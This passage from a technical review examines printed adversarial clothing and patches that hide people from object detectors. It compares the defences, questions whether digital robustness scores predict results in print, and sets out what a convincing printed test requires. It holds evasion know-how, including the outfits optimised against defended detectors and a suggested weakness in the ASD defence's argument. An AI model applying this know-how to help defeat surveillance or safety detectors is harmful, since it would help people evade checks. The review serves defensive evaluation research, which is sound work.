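Clothes with patterns made for the undefended detector rarely fooled the trained one, but those made for the trained detector fooled the undefended one in 67.97% of frames. An attacker who doesn't know which version is in use would do best with the outfit made for all three detectors, which had an ASR of 96.09% on the undefended detector and 64.84% on the trained one. Of the nine defences Zhang and colleagues tested against this outfit, the trained detector had the lowest ASR.

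### Angle and distance

Zhang and colleagues tested the outfit made for all three detectors at different angles and distances. At four metres, most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera. The researchers think this is because the side of the body is narrower and shows less of the pattern. When the wearer faced the camera, the ASR was above 80% for every defence. The l-infinity-trained detector's average ASR of 64.84% over the full turn is therefore much lower than its ASR from the front, the view a camera above an entrance would usually have.

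Each actor was then filmed walking towards and away from the camera, showing their front and back at various distances. The undefended detector missed the wearer in 99.22% of these frames on average, so distance alone didn't stop the attack from working.

They also averaged the results over all viewing angles at each distance. The attack success rate fell as distance increased for every defence except the l-infinity-trained detector and Jedi, which finds and paints over areas of an image with unusually complex detail. It stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested.

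The trained detector did worse as the wearer moved away, even though resizing the image removes detail from the pattern. Zhang and colleagues think this is because l-infinity training makes a detector less able to find small objects. With the example camera from the earlier distance calculation and an input 416 pixels wide, a person 1.8 metres tall would be about 146 pixels tall at four metres and 73 at eight.

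If they are right, the trained detector would miss some people at long range even in ordinary clothes, so the pattern doesn't explain all the misses there. The published comparison at other distances uses only the outfit made for all three, so the outfit made for the undefended detector can't serve as a control. The result at four metres is therefore better evidence that the adaptive pattern works than the results at longer distances.

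### What the clothes leave open about patch training

The clothes show that an adaptive printed pattern can defeat l-infinity training, but the detector in this test wasn't trained on patches, so the result may not hold for one that was.

The clothes also gave the attacker far more room than a patch would, and defences that look for patches were of little use against them. SAC and NAPGuard, which works similarly, had exactly the same printed ASR as the undefended detector for all four outfits, probably because they detected no patches in the clothes.

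A small adaptive patch may not work as well in print as adversarial clothes. In a digital test by Li and colleagues, the l-infinity-trained detector had an AP50 of 56.1 against a patch made for it, compared with 5.97 against the rendered clothes.

### Adversarial training with a spectral filter

A more recent defence adds a filter to an l-infinity-trained detector. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which blurs areas of unusually strong contrast before the detector processes the image. Xiaolin Hu is also an author of this paper.

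ASD finds these areas with a wavelet transform, which measures contrast at several scales. The program turns the image grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the values in a block are $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it calculates

$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

These are the differences between the right and left columns, between the bottom and top rows, and between the two diagonals. A block of uniform colour scores zero on all three. The program also calculates $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$ for every block, treats the results as a smaller image, and repeats the process on that image, for up to three levels. It then marks the areas where the combined contrast exceeds a threshold and blurs them. The detector runs on four versions of the image, with zero to three levels of filtering,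 and the program merges the resulting boxes.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked. One attack optimised the pattern through both the filter and the detector. Another added a penalty for strong contrast, and a third limited the range of pixel values, both to keep the filter from detecting the pattern. In the AdvPatch test, the strongest of these attacks cut the AP50 of ASD without adversarial training to 58.78. With the l-infinity-trained detector behind the filter, the lowest AP50 was 88.00.

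The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN. The attacks in the first four rows are digital and were optimised on the defended system. Those in the last two rows are real clothes, optimised on the undefended detector.

| Attack | l-infinity training | l-infinity training and ASD |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, digital | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt (a larger patch on a shirt), digital | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture clothes, digital | 29.08 | 70.08 |
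| AdvCaT clothes, digital | 39.59 | 54.64 |
| AdvTexture clothes, filmed | 99.01 | 100.00 |
| AdvCaT clothes, filmed | 100.00 | 100.00 |

ASD raises the score by 15 to 52 points in all four adaptive tests. The l-infinity-trained detector on its own does far worse against the larger AdvTshirt patch than against AdvPatch, which fits the earlier finding that defences weaken as the attacked area grows. The gain from ASD also depends on the detector. Average AP50 over the four attacks rose from 47.66 to 57.81 with YOLOv8 and from 21.53 to 56.23 with FCOS.

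Zhang, Chang and colleagues used videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, as Li and colleagues did, and printed no new clothes. They had six videos for each attack, showing three people in an indoor and an outdoor scene, and took 32 frames from each, for 192 images per attack.

In these videos, L-infinity training alone was enough to detect nearly everyone in the AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, so PBCAT's success against the same two kinds of clothing doesn't show that adding patches to the training helped against printed patterns.

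We can't tell from the videos whether an adaptive printed attack would defeat ASD. An l-infinity-trained Faster R-CNN scored 99.01 and 100.00 on old clothes, but in the 2025 study an outfit made for such a detector hid the wearers in 76.56% of frames. Zhang, Chang and colleagues describe the non-adaptive setting as weaker but more realistic. That is reasonable if the attacker can't get the defended model's weights, but less convincing when the detector and the filter's code are both public.

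Part of their argument for combining the filter with l-infinity training also has a gap. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the wavelet contrast of the change at level $i$ is at most $2^i\varepsilon$. They then conclude the converse, that a low-contrast pattern must involve only small pixel changes, which l-infinity training already covers. The converse is false, because painting an area a single flat colour can change every pixel a great deal while leaving the contrast inside the area at zero. An attacker could therefore look for large, smooth blobs with soft edges, which cameras also record well.

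The attack that penalised strong contrast would favour such blobs, and it lowered AP50 only to 88.00. This is some evidence that the gap doesn't matter much for a patch of ordinary size, though they report results for only one strength of the penalty. Their clothing tests leave out the unrestricted pattern from the 2025 study. AdvTexture has to repeat like wallpaper and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, so both give the attacker less freedom. The l-infinity-trained detector scored about 29 and 40 against these two, compared with 5.97 against the unrestricted pattern.

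In their wavelet measurements, patches made for an undefended detector had much more contrast than ordinary images at fine scales but about the same at the coarsest scale, which compares areas 32 pixels wide. Patches made for an l-infinity-trained detector had more contrast than ordinary images at every scale, including the coarsest. Large shapes survive blur and resizing better than small ones, so the extra contrast at the coarsest scale may help explain why the clothes made for the trained detector worked so well on camera. The measurements cover only AdvPatch and AdvTexture patterns, and nobody has compared how much of its effect each kind of pattern loses in print.

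### The missing test of a patch-trained model

Apparently no one has published an adaptive printed test of PBCAT, Vax-a-Net or any other patch-trained classifier or detector, though two studies come close.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test with 30 printed patches and 540 frames from a phone camera. The defences it discusses there, such as NAPGuard, suppress or remove the patch rather than train the detector itself on patches.

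*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) tests an adversarially trained network on the road, but the network estimates distance from a single image rather than detecting or classifying objects. In the test, a car drove with an adversarial patch on its rear. The original network's depth map had a hole where the patch was, and the trained network's did not. The test used the same settings as an earlier attack, so the patch was probably not made for the trained network. Like Li and colleagues, the paper argues that success in digital tests implies success in the real world.

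The clothing study is consistent with a narrow version of that argument. The l-infinity-trained detector had already failed the adaptive digital test, with an AP50 of 5.97, before anyone printed the clothes. PBCAT did much better in adaptive digital tests with clothing, but those tests used only the two restricted kinds of outfit, and stronger attacks may exist.

### How much success the attacker recovers

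The recovery measure $R$ allows a rough comparison across the studies. For attack success rates, $R$ is the rise in the defended model's rate from the old pattern to the new one, divided by the rise needed to match the undefended model's rate.

| Model and training | Attack | Test | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Vax-a-Net | Patch covering 10% of the image | Digital | 39% |
| VGG19, Vax-a-Net | Patch covering 25% of the image | Digital | 71% |
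| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50), trained against a patch generator | Patch covering 5–25% of the image | Digital | 94% |
| Faster R-CNN, l-infinity training | Full outfit | Digital | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, l-infinity training | Full outfit | Printed | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN, l-infinity training and ASD | AdvPatch | Digital | 9% |

The rows use different measures (accuracy, mAP, AP50 and ASR), so small differences between rows mean little. PBCAT isn't in the table because Li and colleagues used different attacks for their adaptive and non-adaptive tests.

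In print, an attacker who used EOT regained about four-fifths of the attack success that l-infinity training had removed. Zhang and colleagues used the same rendering, transformations and jittering for all four outfits, but the outfit made for the undefended detector fooled the defended one in only 5.47% of frames. EOT helps a pattern stay effective when it is printed on cloth and captured by a camera, but in this test the pattern beat the defence only when the optimiser had access to the defended model.

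For patch training, the only evidence on whether attacks recover when remade for the defended model is digital, and the results vary with the training method. Training against a generator left detectors almost as exposed as before. PBCAT is more likely to resist a printed pattern, because it kept a much higher score under adaptive attack. An outfit made for it with the unrestricted method of Zhang and colleagues would be a harder test than any so far, and even a digital version of that test hasn't been reported.

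## Does a digital robustness score predict the physical one?

Without an adaptive printed test, the case for using patch-trained models in the real world rests mostly on their digital scores. Two of the teams that developed such training have argued that digital scores are good enough.

### Why a digital test might be enough

Li and colleagues write that testing a defence against digital versions of physical attacks is "sufficient", because printing errors and changes in lighting make the attacks less successful in front of a camera. Wu and colleagues call their DOA results with simulated stickers a lower bound on robustness to real ones, since a real sticker also has to work from several viewpoints.

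*Jujutsu* (2021) provides some direct evidence for this view. This defence for classifiers finds the area of an image where a patch probably sits, blanks out part of it and fills in the gap. Against pasted patches, it had to blank out a large part of the area before the classifier recovered, but a small part was enough on video frames of a mobile phone next to a printed patch. *Jujutsu* attributes this difference to the camera, which had already altered the pattern and made it easier to neutralise.

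*TPatch* (2024) tested a patch that stays harmless until the attacker triggers it. Its success rate at hiding objects from three detectors was 88.4% in digital tests and 100% in road tests. This doesn't show that printing made the patch stronger, because the road figure is the highest success rate in any 150 consecutive frames. In a one-minute video at 30 frames per second, a patch that worked for the first five seconds and then failed would score 100% on this measure and 8% on the ordinary attack success rate.

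The argument is easier to check when it is written out. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(S, X)$ be a model's accuracy on a set of images $X$ when the attacker uses the worst pattern in a set $S$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S,X) = \min_{p \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[a(x,p)\big]$$

Here $a(x,p)$ is 1 if the model gives the right answer when pattern $p$ appears in image $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $D$ be the patterns that the digital test allows and $P$ the patterns as they look after printing and photographing. $X_d$ stands for the benchmark images and $X_c$ for scenes in front of a real camera. The sufficiency argument then says that

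$$\mathrm{Acc}(P, X_c) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Acc}(D, X_c) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Acc}(D, X_d) \;\approx\; \text{the measured digital score}$$

Each of the three links needs its own premise:

- The digital set contains every printed pattern. The worst pattern in $D$ is then at least as bad as the worst one in $P$.
- The camera does no harm of its own, so the model copes with real footage at least as well as with benchmark images.
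- The attack in the digital test comes close to the worst pattern in $D$. If it falls well short, the measured score is too high and isn't a lower bound.

A given patch weakened in print on the undefended models described earlier, but that doesn't establish this chain. The result compares one pattern before and after printing, while the argument requires comparing the worst digital pattern with the worst physical one.

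### Printed patterns outside the digital set

A printed patch can easily be larger than the ones in the digital test. In the *Jujutsu* experiment, the researchers had to enlarge the box that marks the suspected patch because the printed patch took up more of the image than the digital one. A larger patch can severely reduce robustness, as the collapse of the DOA-trained face classifier against larger patches showed.

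PBCAT's protection extends beyond the colours it trained on, so its colour limit in training matters less than it might seem. That limit is 64/255, which means that on a mid-grey shirt with a brightness of 128, the training attack can only reach values between 64 and 192. Li and colleagues halved the limit to 32/255 for the two other detectors they trained, FCOS and DN-DETR, which narrows the range to 96 to 160. A printed pattern in strong black and white goes well beyond either range. But the sufficiency argument depends on the patterns used in the test, and Li and colleagues tested PBCAT with the original patch and clothing attacks, which have no such limit. It reached an AP50 of 77.6 against full-strength patches.

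A digital test can also include patterns that no printer could reproduce. Li and colleagues tested detectors on COCO photographs with patches optimised without the total variation term that keeps a pattern smooth, and they note that such patches would be relatively difficult to make physically. PBCAT's AP50 over all object categories was 37.8, compared with 30.7 for l-infinity training and 18.4 for the undefended detector. A printed test would probably be milder.

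The effects of viewpoint and lighting are harder to judge. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of about 14,000 driving images, uses software to adjust patches to the angle and lighting of each scene. It criticises simply pasting in a patch, which it says "violates all the physical constraints". Yuan and Zhang add that with a fixed set of images, a tester can't move the camera around one patch in one place. These objections show that a pasted patch is a poor copy of a real one, but not that a real one is more dangerous. Glare, folds and odd angles usually weaken a pattern. The premise would fail only if an attacker could exploit these effects, for instance by optimising the pattern through a camera, as Biton and colleagues did with their projector.

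### Digital attacks that fall short of the worst case

The weakest premise is that the digital attack is close to the worst case. In tests by Li and colleagues, the l-infinity-trained Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 30.5 against AdvTexture clothes. The same detector's AP50 was 5.97 against the unrestricted outfit by Zhang and colleagues, which hid its wearers in most frames once printed.

The figure of 30.5 was a lower bound for one kind of outfit, but the attacker could choose another, so anyone who had treated it as a general lower bound would have been badly misled. Some of the difference may come from image size, because Zhang and colleagues shrank their images to 416 by 416 pixels.

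Ad-YOLO, which learns patches as an extra class, is a second example. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that Ad-YOLO raised Faster R-CNN's average AP50 from 46.37 to 72.77 against a range of patches optimised on the undefended detector. Li and colleagues optimised the patch on their own version of the defended detector and found a gain of only about 2 points, although the two results come from different patches and implementations.

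A digital attack can also fail because the optimiser gets stuck. In the same benchmark, attacks aimed at a defence called PAD did little more damage than ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to PAD's large, complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to compute useful gradients. PAD may still have a serious weakness that these attacks didn't find. An attacker can compute an adversarially trained model's gradients directly, so its digital score is easier to trust, provided that the testers also try large and unrestricted patterns.

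### Failures that come from the camera

A model may do badly on camera footage for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that a score for a physical attack must account for how well the model performs in the same conditions without the attack. One reason to do this is that the l-infinity-trained detector appears to have difficulty detecting distant people.

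Some defences also make detection worse on harmless patterns, but adversarial training didn't in one test. Zhang and colleagues rendered a figure in clothes with a random, non-adversarial texture. On Faster R-CNN, AP50 was 88.52 with no defence, 48.46 with SAC and 93.72 with l-infinity adversarial training. On FCOS, it was 63.67 with no defence and 91.56 with l-infinity adversarial training.

Printing can also remove the feature that some defences use to find patches. In digital tests in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the defence SAC raised the mAP of the YOLOv5s detector from 28.47 to 74.21 against a patch by Thys and colleagues. Jing and colleagues then printed this patch and eight others and photographed people holding them. On these photographs, SAC did not change the precision-recall curve of another detector, YOLOv8n.

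Six of the nine patches were designed to look natural, and SAC had done little against most of those in the digital tests either. SAC had helped in a digital test, but it evidently didn't help with the other three patches in print. Jing and colleagues point out that SAC learned to find patches from noise-like digital examples. Adversarial training doesn't use a separate patch finder, so it is less prone to this failure, though an adversarially trained model could still learn to rely on the crisp look of a pasted patch.

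### Nine defences ranked twice

The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough numerical check because it reports digital and printed results for the same nine defences and four outfits. The table uses the outfit optimised on three detectors together, since it was the strongest overall. Rank 1 is best for the defender. Only the l-infinity-trained detector is adversarially trained in the usual sense.

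| Defence | How it works | Digital AP50 | Digital rank | Printed ASR | Printed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Paints over areas with very complex detail | 17.24 | 1 | 87.50% | 5 |
| l-infinity training | Trains on faint noise across the image | 11.08 | 2 | 64.84% | 1 |
| FNC | Limits the size of internal feature values | 3.71 | 3 | 98.44% | 9 |
| Universal Defensive Frame | Adds a trained border to the image | 1.65 | 4 | 81.25% | 3 |
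| Local Gradient Smoothing | Smooths areas with sharp pixel changes | 1.19 | 5 | 82.81% | 4 |
| IDBD | Looks for complex detail and sharp pixel changes | 0.76 | 6 | 69.53% | 2 |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 0.60 | 7.5 | 96.09% | 7.5 |
| NAPGuard | Finds and removes patches | 0.60 | 7.5 | 96.09% | 7.5 |
| APE | Clips unusual features in suspected patches | 0.36 | 9 | 94.53% | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of defence $i$ and $n$ as the number of defences, it is

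$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 80}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.33$$

This correlation isn't in the study. With only nine defences, it would have to be about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. It is also sensitive to individual defences, since leaving out FNC alone would raise it to 0.61. For the other outfits, the correlation is 0.59 (made for the undefended detector), 0.58 (made for FNC) and −0.39 (made for the l-infinity-trained detector).

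The digital and printed results disagree most for Jedi. It has the highest digital score against the outfit made for the l-infinity-trained detector, with an AP50 of 24.18, but the worst printed result, with an ASR of 83.59% compared with 67.97% without any defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Jedi's good digital results depend on the rendering, which is less realistic than film. A rendered texture may keep more of the detail that Jedi relies on than filmed cloth does, but they didn't test this.

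The correlation is also low because nearly every defence failed the digital test. Seven of the nine digital scores lie between 0.36 and 3.71, so the order of those seven defences means little.

The two measures also treat low-confidence boxes differently, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring rather than the printing. A defence that lowered the confidence of every box equally would have the same AP but could have a much worse ASR.

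The printed ranking also changes with distance. The table's printed results were measured at four metres. When Zhang and colleagues varied the distance, the Universal Defensive Frame and Local Gradient Smoothing did much better beyond six metres, while IDBD and Jedi did better close up. A digital score would therefore have to predict a separate printed ranking for each distance.

### One trained detector and four outfits

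Digital and printed results agree better when the defence stays the same and the attack changes. For the l-infinity-trained detector, the digital test ranked the outfit made for this detector as the most damaging, followed by the one made for all three, the one made for the undefended detector and the one made for FNC. In the printed test, the last two changed places, giving a rank correlation of 0.8.

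With only four points, four of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.8 or better by chance. The size of the differences is more convincing. The two outfits whose optimisation included this detector did severe damage in both tests, and the other two did little in either. The digital test separated the strong outfits from the weak ones and misordered only the two weak ones.

These figures are also consistent with a lower bound. Subtracting the ASR from 100% gives the share of frames in which the detector found the wearer.

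| Outfit made for | Digital AP50 | Wearer found in print |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 62.65 | 94.53% |
| l-infinity-trained detector | 5.97 | 23.44% |
| Detector with FNC | 69.12 | 92.19% |
| All three together | 11.08 | 35.16% |

The printed figure is higher in every row. Because AP also counts low-confidence boxes, the difference probably understates how much easier the printed test was. With each of two other defences, Jedi and FNC, the printed detection rate was lower than the digital AP50 for three of the four outfits.

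### Thirty printed patches and an iPhone

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tests more printed patterns. The researchers printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees, for a total of 540 frames. They also built a dataset called APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), which contains 94,000 images with 94 patches pasted in, drawn from 13 attack methods aimed at 11 detectors.

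That is an average of 18 frames per patch, too few to cover every patch at each combination of distance, light and angle, so the test shows average trends better than it shows the effect of any single patch. The attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with AP rising from 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP scores 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. The attacks were also stronger in dim light than in bright light, so a test in a well-lit room could overstate how well a defence works at dusk.

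The researchers conclude that defences that do well digitally generally hold up in print too. Two of them, NAPGuard and Local Gradient Smoothing, removed the effect of a printed patch at several distances and angles. But many other defences overtook PAD in print, although its digital AP50, averaged over all 11 detectors, was 76.12. That was second only to the 76.53 of NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot patches. The digital averages were 75.94 for NAPGuard, 71.58 for Local Gradient Smoothing and 30.74 for the undefended detectors.

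PAD looks for two signs of a patch. One is that the patch has little in common with its surroundings, which the program measures by how well each small window of the image predicts its neighbours. The other is that the patch has a different image quality from the rest of the picture. To find such areas, PAD compresses the whole image again at a quality setting $Q$ and measures how much each pixel changes:

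$$D(x,y,Q) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i) - f_Q(x,y,i)\big]^2$$

Here $f(x,y,i)$ is the value of the pixel at position $(x,y)$ in colour channel $i$, $f_Q$ is its value after compression, and $c$ is the number of channels. An area changes least if it was already compressed at a setting close to $Q$. A pasted patch stands out because it comes from a different file with its own compression history, whereas a printed patch goes through the same lens, sensor and compression as everything around it.

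Jing and colleagues foresaw this problem. In their digital tests, image quality alone was usually the better of the two signs, with an mAP of 86.3 against one patch, compared with 78.6 for the other sign. They expected the other sign to work better in print. The benchmark researchers attribute PAD's drop to a different cause: it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. Both explanations could be true, since PAD may make more mistakes when it can use only one sign.

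PAD's developers, Jing and colleagues, took 1,100 photographs of people holding nine printed patches in five scenes, and PAD outperformed SAC and Jedi. This doesn't really conflict with the benchmark, where SAC and Jedi were among the weaker defences. They also chose photographs in which the attacks succeeded relatively often. That is a sensible way to test whether PAD can remove a working patch, but it gives less weight to scenes in which the patch fails and PAD's main effect might be to delete a person.

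The benchmark provides little evidence about patch adversarial training, because only one of its 11 defences, Ad-YOLO, resembles it. The researchers describe Ad-YOLO as adversarial training because it optimises the patches and the model in turn. It ranked fifth of the nine defences in the main digital comparison, with a score of 63.12. The good agreement between digital and printed results therefore comes mainly from defences that find or suppress patches.

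### Three predictions to keep apart

People may use a digital score to judge whether a defence helps at all, which attack is the most dangerous, or which defence is best. The evidence on whether the score predicts physical results differs for each of these uses.

A defence that greatly improves the digital score usually helps in print too. The clothing study tests 36 pairings of a defence with an outfit, and in six of them the defence raised the digital AP50 by more than 10 points over the undefended detector. The table shows how the printed ASR changed in those six cases.

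| Defence | Outfit made for | Change in digital AP50 | Change in printed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity training | Undefended detector | +62.6 | −90.6 |
| l-infinity training | Detector with FNC | +67.2 | −70.3 |
| l-infinity training | All three together | +10.9 | −31.3 |
| FNC | l-infinity-trained detector | +17.9 | −21.1 |
| Jedi | All three together | +17.1 | −8.6 |
| Jedi | l-infinity-trained detector | +19.8 | +15.6 |

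The defence helped in print in five of the six cases. In the other 30 pairings, the digital change was small and predicted almost nothing about the printed change, which ranged from 71 points better to 21 points worse. Local Gradient Smoothing had a digital AP50 of only 4.41 against the outfit made for FNC, but the printed outfit hid the wearer in just 13.28% of frames. So a poor digital score doesn't prove that a defence will fail in print. This is consistent with the sufficiency argument, which is only that a good digital score will carry over to print.

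Vax-a-Net is the only patch-trained model with published figures for both digital and physical tests, and its improvement carried over to printed patches. Its 56% accuracy against printed patches falls between its digital scores against non-adaptive patches that covered 10% and 25% of the image. The size of the printed patch isn't known, so the result doesn't show whether digital accuracy is a lower bound on physical accuracy.

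The prediction also applies only to the model tested. Li and colleagues found that l-infinity training protected Faster R-CNN fairly well against digital clothing attacks, but a DN-DETR detector trained the same way scored 0.0 and 0.1, slightly below the undefended version. L-infinity training also lowered FCOS's AP50 under the patch attack from 53.9 to 29.9.

Digital tests are moderately good at identifying the most dangerous attack. In the clothing study, the outfit with the strongest digital effect was also the strongest in print, or tied for strongest, for five of the nine defences, including the l-infinity-trained detector. The digital test was far off for Local Gradient Smoothing. Digital AP50 was 0.87 with the outfit made for the undefended detector and 1.19 with the one made for all three, so the two attacks looked equally strong. In print, the first hid the wearer in 28.12% of frames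 and the second in 82.81%.

The ranking of attacks also depends on how much physical change the digital test simulates. *DePatch* (2024) compares several attacks on person detectors, both in plain digital images and after simulated physical changes, some of which cover part of the patch. AdvTexture and the patch by Thys and colleagues performed about as well as DePatch in the plain images, but DePatch lost much less of its strength under the simulated changes. The parts of an ordinary patch depend on one another, so damage to one part weakens the whole. A test without these changes could therefore lead a defender to prepare for the wrong attack.

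Digital tests are least reliable for predicting which defence will work best in print. The defence that did best digitally also did best in print for only two of the four outfits, and both times it was the l-infinity-trained detector facing an outfit made for another model. Against the outfits whose optimisation included that detector, Jedi did best digitally but came fifth and last in print. PAD's fall in the APDE test also supports this.

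These reversals mostly involve very different kinds of defence, so digital comparisons between two adversarially trained detectors may be more reliable. Against digital AdvTexture clothes, PBCAT scored about twice as high as l-infinity training on the same detector. But this is also a ranking of defences, and no published printed test has measured both detectors against patterns made for each of them.

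## What would a convincing printed test require?

If a patch-trained detector finds nearly everyone in a printed test, the defence may be strong. But the pattern may also have lost its effect when printed, or the attacker may have made it for a different model. The published tests leave at least one of these other explanations open, and a better test would rule out both.

### Prints and controls

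Experimenters should optimise some patterns on the defended model and others on its undefended version, then run all the footage through both models. The patterns made for the undefended model check the printing, because if they no longer fool that model, the prints are too weak to test the defence. The clothes made by Zhang and colleagues pass this check, since the undefended detector missed the person wearing the outfit made for it in nearly every frame.

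That check can't show whether the optimiser got stuck on the defended model and produced a poor pattern. Experimenters can test for this before printing by enlarging the digital patch step by step. A patch that covers the whole person should always work, because it leaves nothing of the person to detect, so an attack that fails even at that size is broken.

Each test also needs harmless prints the same size as the patch. A plain grey print shows how many misses come from covering part of the person, and a print with scrambled colours shows how many come from a garish surface. Zhang and colleagues tested a random texture only digitally, and Yan and colleagues compared their printed patch with no patch. With the camera from the earlier distance calculation, Yan and colleagues' 24 cm patch fills a quarter of the frame at half a metre, so a blank card might also have hidden the person.

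Random patterns seem to do little beyond covering part of the image. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) tested a large set of classifiers on photographs with random or optimised patches pasted in. Accuracy with random patches had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on clean images. The correlation fell to 0.85 for optimised patches, so some classifiers lost much more accuracy than their clean accuracy would suggest.

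There are two ways to use a control. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, argue that subtraction can understate an attack when the control itself causes many failures. They use a conditional attack success rate instead:

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

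Here $G$ is the set of images in which the model finds the person behind a grey patch, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on image $i$ with the adversarial patch and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector misses a person in 40 of 100 positions with the grey print and in 70 with the adversarial one, and 35 positions are in both sets of misses. Subtracting the two miss rates gives 30 percentage points. The detector found the person in 60 positions with the grey print and missed them in 70 − 35 = 35 of those with the adversarial one, so the conditional rate is 35/60, or 58%.

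Liang and colleagues work with image files, so their grey and adversarial images match exactly outside the patch. Experimenters using a camera can only approximate this match. They would have to fix the camera on a tripod, mark the positions on the floor and swap the prints before the light changes. They would also need photographs without a print, taken in the same session.

A convincing test needs more than one print per model, because two optimisation runs on the same model can produce different patterns. Yan and colleagues repeated their optimisation from four random starting points and got similar digital scores, but patches with similar digital scores may still print differently. Gittings and colleagues relied on a single patch, as did Chiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues made one outfit for each target.

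### How much 128 frames can show

The number of images limits what a test can show. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of frames behind each percentage, so the calculations here use the 128 inferred earlier. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent frames, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

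with $z = 1.96$. The l-infinity-trained detector's ASR is then between about 3% and 11% for the outfit made for the undefended detector, and between 69% and 83% for the outfit made for the trained detector itself. These intervals are far apart.

The ranking of defences is much less certain. Against the outfit made for all three detectors, l-infinity training came first with an ASR of 64.84% and IDBD second with 69.53%. They differ by six missed frames (83 against 89), and their intervals (56% to 73% and 61% to 77%) mostly overlap.

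Both defences processed the same footage, so they can be compared more sharply using only the frames where one found the wearer and the other didn't. If there were six such frames and l-infinity training succeeded on all of them, a gap this lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If there were 34, split 20 to 14, the figure would be about 39%. The published totals fit either case, so experimenters should release results frame by frame.

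All these intervals assume that the frames are independent, and they aren't. If each of the two actors supplied 64 frames of a full turn, neighbouring frames differ by less than 6 degrees. A detector that misses one will probably miss the next. A standard correction replaces $n$ with an effective number of frames:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per wearer and $\rho$ is the correlation between two frames of the same wearer. Even a modest correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, reduces 128 frames to about 18. The intervals widen to roughly 1% to 26% and 53% to 90%. They still don't overlap, so the main finding survives, but the ranking of the defences doesn't.

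The test also needs to show how much results vary between people, and two people give almost no information about that, however many frames are filmed. A 95% confidence interval calculated from two wearers multiplies the standard error by 12.7, compared with about 2.1 for 24 independent sessions.

### What counts as a success

Zhang and colleagues set both the confidence threshold and the required overlap at 0.5. Other rules would give other numbers from the same footage.

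Liang and colleagues show how much the overlap rule matters. They tested ordinary detectors and small vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and return the coordinates of a box. With a required overlap of 0.5, the attack succeeded against two of the vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, in 20.1% and 55.2% of cases. With a required overlap of 0.9, the rates were 95.6% and 68.6%, so Qwen3-VL-2B now appeared to be the more vulnerable of the two. Qwen3-VL-2B always returned a box, but often a slightly misplaced one, which counts as a failure under a strict rule. PaliGemma 2-3B mostly returned no box, which is a failure under any rule.

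Failures can be sorted into missing boxes, boxes drawn around the patch instead of the person, and boxes somewhere else. A planner that receives a misplaced box has no warning of the error. The mix of failures can change with the scene. In everyday photographs, the patch made InternVL3-2B return no box in 56.7% of cases and a misplaced box in 1.0%. In street images, the figures were 4.6% and 29.5%.

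For patches that create false objects, Braunegg and colleagues used a looser rule because a patch can set off many small detections. They accepted any box that overlapped the patch by at least 0.10, but ignored boxes more than twice the patch's size to avoid counting detections of the bench it was lying on. Raising the required overlap to 0.50 made little difference to their results.

Adversarial training may change how confident a detector is in general, so a shared confidence threshold can favour one model over another. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold before looking at any attack, so that both produce the same number of false boxes on ordinary footage.

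A classifier test needs to report both how often the model outputs the attacker's chosen label and how much its accuracy falls. When Pintor and colleagues tested three l-infinity-trained classifiers on photographs with pasted patches, the chosen label appeared in at most 0.5% of images, but the classifiers' accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. Reporting only the first result would suggest that the patches had no effect.

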